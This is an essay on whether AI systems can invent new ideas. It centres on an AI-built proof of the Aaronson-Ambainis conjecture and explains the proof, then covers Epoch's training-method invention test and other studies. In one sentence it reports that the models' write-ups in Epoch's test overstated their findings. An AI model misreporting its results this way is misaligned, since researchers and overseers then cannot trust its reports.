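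The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of Var(p)/d, where Var(p) is the variance of p and d is its degree. An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value, and repeating until p hardly varies. Earlier general bounds shrank exponentially as the degree grew. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives a bound proportional to Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶, so doubling the degree divides it by only 64.

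### The system and the people around it

David Turturean of PSI chose the problem, built the software that organised the research, and ran it with instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The instances searched the literature, proposed ideas, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. That version guaranteed an influence of (Var(p)/d)²². After being asked to work on related open problems, the instances also reduced the exponent to 11 and then to 7.

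Three days is very little time for a problem that had been open since 2008, but we can't infer from that how much the system had to search. Many instances can try a large number of ideas in three days, and Turturean's timeline covers only the statements and methods that ended up in the paper. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the software contributed compared with the model.

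Another group's experience suggests that the missing step wasn't easy to find with AI help. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, report spending four months on a related route with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. They reached similar ideas but lacked one inequality. Four days after PSI's announcement, they used a special case of that inequality to write a much shorter proof. Their models and way of working differed from PSI's, so the comparison can't show whether PSI succeeded because of its model, its software or luck.

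### What was new in the proof

A simple example of the proof uses a function f of two bits, which outputs no for 11 and yes for 00, 01 and 10. A fractional certificate for an input gives each bit a weight, so that any set of flips that changes the output has a total weight of at least 1. At 11, flipping either bit changes the output, so each bit needs a weight of 1 and the certificate's total weight is 2. At 00, only flipping both bits changes the output, so weights of one half are enough and the total is 1. The total is also 1 for the other two inputs.

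Researchers had already defined these certificates, extended them to polynomials, and shown that a polynomial of degree d has certificates of size at most about d². In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed using this bound to prove the conjecture. They would turn the polynomial into yes-or-no questions by asking whether its value exceeds a threshold, then show that small certificates force some bit to be influential. But the inequality they needed is false, because it involves the certificates for only one of the two answers.

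The new proof replaces it with an inequality that uses both:

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost over yes-inputs) × (average of 1/cost over no-inputs)

Both averages run over all inputs, and inputs with the other answer count as zero. For f, the right-hand side is 4 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/8, and each bit's true influence is 1/2. Averages are essential because inputs close to the threshold have very large certificates, which would make a worst-case bound useless. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, written for other specialists, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) write that, as far as they know, even the version for ordinary certificates was new.

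To prove the inequality, the models rearranged the yes-inputs. Each yes-input moves to another yes-input as close as possible to its opposite, the input with every bit flipped. If a bit stays the same, that counts as a failure on that bit. Influence measures how many yes-inputs become no-inputs when only a given bit flips, and the number of failures on that bit must not exceed this count. For f, this allows one failure on each bit.

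The rearrangement must also flip certain bits of certain inputs, and the proof uses this requirement to deal with the heavily weighted bits in a no-input's certificate. Any yes-input must still differ from the no-input by a total weight of at least 1, so the remaining difference must be spread over many light bits. This leads to many failures and therefore high influence.

Without the required flips, a simple argument works. Blanc and colleagues know of no similar argument that works with them. The models used a determinant, which adds up all possible rearrangements with plus and minus signs. For f there are six:

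| Rearrangement | Failures on bit 1 | Failures on bit 2 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | 3 | 3 | +s³t³ |
| Swap 00 and 01 | 3 | 1 | −s³t |
| Swap 00 and 10 | 1 | 3 | −st³ |
| Swap 01 and 10 | 1 | 1 | −st |
| 00 → 01 → 10 → 00 | 1 | 1 | +st |
| 00 → 10 → 01 → 00 | 1 | 1 | +st |

The exponents of s and t count the failures. Two of the three st terms cancel, which leaves one. If 00 has to flip its first bit, only the third and sixth rearrangements qualify, and their sum is st − st³. The lowest term is still st, so some rearrangement meets the requirement and stays within the limit on failures. The proof shows that the lowest terms always match this way, for any number of bits.

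This step is related to Reimer's butterfly lemma from 2000, which guarantees a rearrangement with the required flips but does not limit failures. According to Turturean, the models found the lemma in the literature before proposing any of the proof's main statements, and aimed for a version for fractional certificates. Blanc and colleagues say Reimer's proof also uses linear algebra but is "entirely different".

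The experts therefore see the proof as a combination of known ideas and some new parts. The certificates, the bound on their cost, the overall route and the butterfly lemma already existed. The two-sided inequality, the limit on failures and the determinant argument were new. The four specialists told PSI that everything "is brought together in a rather magical way". Although Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years of work, the proof was clearly not a stored answer.

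### Results with less familiar ideas

Some other proofs may contain more radical ideas. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that slightly better approximate solutions to many optimization problems are as hard to find as exact ones. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said the released proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of encoding information (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). This was her impression on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proofs, and she suspected a more natural code might also work.

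OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is a good counterexample to the claim that language models "generate the consensus response to hard questions", which Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind made, speaking for himself, at a physics event covered by Physics World. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and the value of ω had been unknown since the 1960s. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω is 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

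Systems from more than one company have this ability. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, on the same day in November, with different bounds.

Models' ability to help with research also developed in stages. In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), Aaronson described how GPT-5 helped him with one step of a proof. After half an hour of failed suggestions and corrections, it proposed studying the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of a matrix, which grows very large when the largest eigenvalue is close to 1. He acknowledged that something similar might have been in the training data, but he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it. A year earlier, models had been much less useful to him on similar problems. This progression from little help to one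 good step to complete proofs fits a difference of degree better than a missing faculty.

### Whether all creativity is recombination

A critic could dismiss the Aaronson-Ambainis proof as a recombination of old results. The usual reply is that all creativity is recombination. Human mathematicians also build on other people's lemmas, and if recombining is all they do, there is no further ability for models to lack.

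Chollet can accept that description of creativity and still disagree with the conclusion. The ability he found missing in 2024 was assembling a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones, so for him recombination is the hard part that needs explaining. A thousand known lemmas can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them useless. Even the right lemmas may need changes before they fit together. Reimer's lemma did not cover failures, so the models had to strengthen it.

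His point is a good objection to the slogan, but it makes the proof stronger evidence for the scaling view. By Turturean's account, the models chose the pieces, changed them and found a way to join them, so at least in this field they had the ability that Chollet said needed explaining.

The source of that ability is still disputed. Chollet has a stronger argument than he had with o3, because PSI did put a search process around its model. But instances of the same model proposed the ideas, tested them and supervised the search, so if this counts as program search, a trained language model did most of it.

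### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested a different kind of invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the design. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the SDPO paper to discover a new method that worked as well. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch measured success as a share of the human gain:

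(model's method − starting point) / (SDPO − starting point)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting point, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the starting point scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that achieved 15% of the gain would score 51.5. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

Judging by its name, SDPO also seems to recombine two familiar techniques, distillation and policy optimization. The models presumably knew a great deal about both, but they didn't find a combination of comparable value.

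Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They are a weaker test of invention because they already knew about SDPO and could have recalled the central idea. But they still fell short of the full gain, so some of the difficulty must lie in making the method work. That difficulty may also account for part of the older models' low scores.

The comparison with people is also harsh on AI models, because SDPO is a published success and many human ideas for training methods fail without anyone hearing of them. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. The bias in the mathematical results favors the models, since companies announce the problems their systems solve. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, and assumed that the company had tried it.

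A test by the AI company Prime Intellect supports the same conclusion as Epoch's. AI agents tried to improve a measured result without internet access. The stronger models made real progress, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

### Questions without a fixed answer

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of a still less structured task. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and asked those researchers to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software reproduced the failures. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had recorded their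 predictions before the runs.

Two questions are a small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. The repeated failures make it less likely that one weak model or badly designed tool was the cause.

| | Aaronson-Ambainis proof | Epoch's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal set by people | An exact statement to prove | A gain to match | An open question |
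| Way to check the work | Reasoning, then Lean | Training a model and measuring it | Expert judgement |
| Knowledge of the field | Decades of papers, including a nearly correct plan | A large literature on training methods | A large literature on AI |
| Experience available | Small examples at almost no cost | A limited number of expensive experiments | The agents' own experiments |
| Result | Proved | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Both papers rejected |

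### Which pattern the results fit

The proofs show that models can solve some problems whose solutions aren't in their training data. They should fail at all such problems if novelty needs a separate faculty that models lack. If novelty is a matter of degree, success should depend on how much relevant practice a model has had and how good its feedback is, and it should improve from one generation of models to the next. ARC Prize predicts something in between, with reasoning models doing well only where their training covers the subject and answers can be checked.

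The results fit ARC Prize's prediction fairly well, but its two conditions don't explain everything. Models know a lot about AI research, so lack of knowledge probably isn't why they did so badly in Epoch's test, which also had a measurable goal. A more important difference may be how much time and money it takes to get feedback. Someone can find a mistake about the two-bit function in a minute, but testing an idea about training means paying for an experiment that may give a noisy result that is hard to interpret. Prime Intellect saw large differences between models in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results.

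This supports the claim that producing new ideas requires no separate faculty, but critics still have a serious argument. Human researchers also face expensive, noisy experiments, and they invented SDPO. If models need far more feedback to invent comparable methods, they are still less efficient at learning, and Chollet defines intelligence by that efficiency. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than people, but those games respond to every action in a fixed way, unlike noisy experiments.

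Part of the contrast may come from differences between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 date from the summer, while PSI used a model that Anthropic hadn't released. A fairer comparison would ask the same model to work on an open conjecture and to invent a training method that people discovered after the model's training ended.

### Who chooses the problem

People chose the main problem in all of these cases. The models in PSI's run set intermediate goals, such as finding a version of Reimer's lemma for fractional certificates, but people had given them the final result to prove. Ginsberg argues that asking good questions is the essence of physics and is still entirely up to people.

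Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, made a similar distinction on Patel's podcast in September 2026, in the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to Zhang (张), in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, O'Neill separated research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose instead to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to human intuition, and nobody on the panel knew whether an AI system could make a similar one.

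Anthropic's estimate of its own work suggests that this gap is narrowing. According to The Decoder, the company says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But that percentage counts every decision equally, and a choice like Radford's can matter more than thousands of others.
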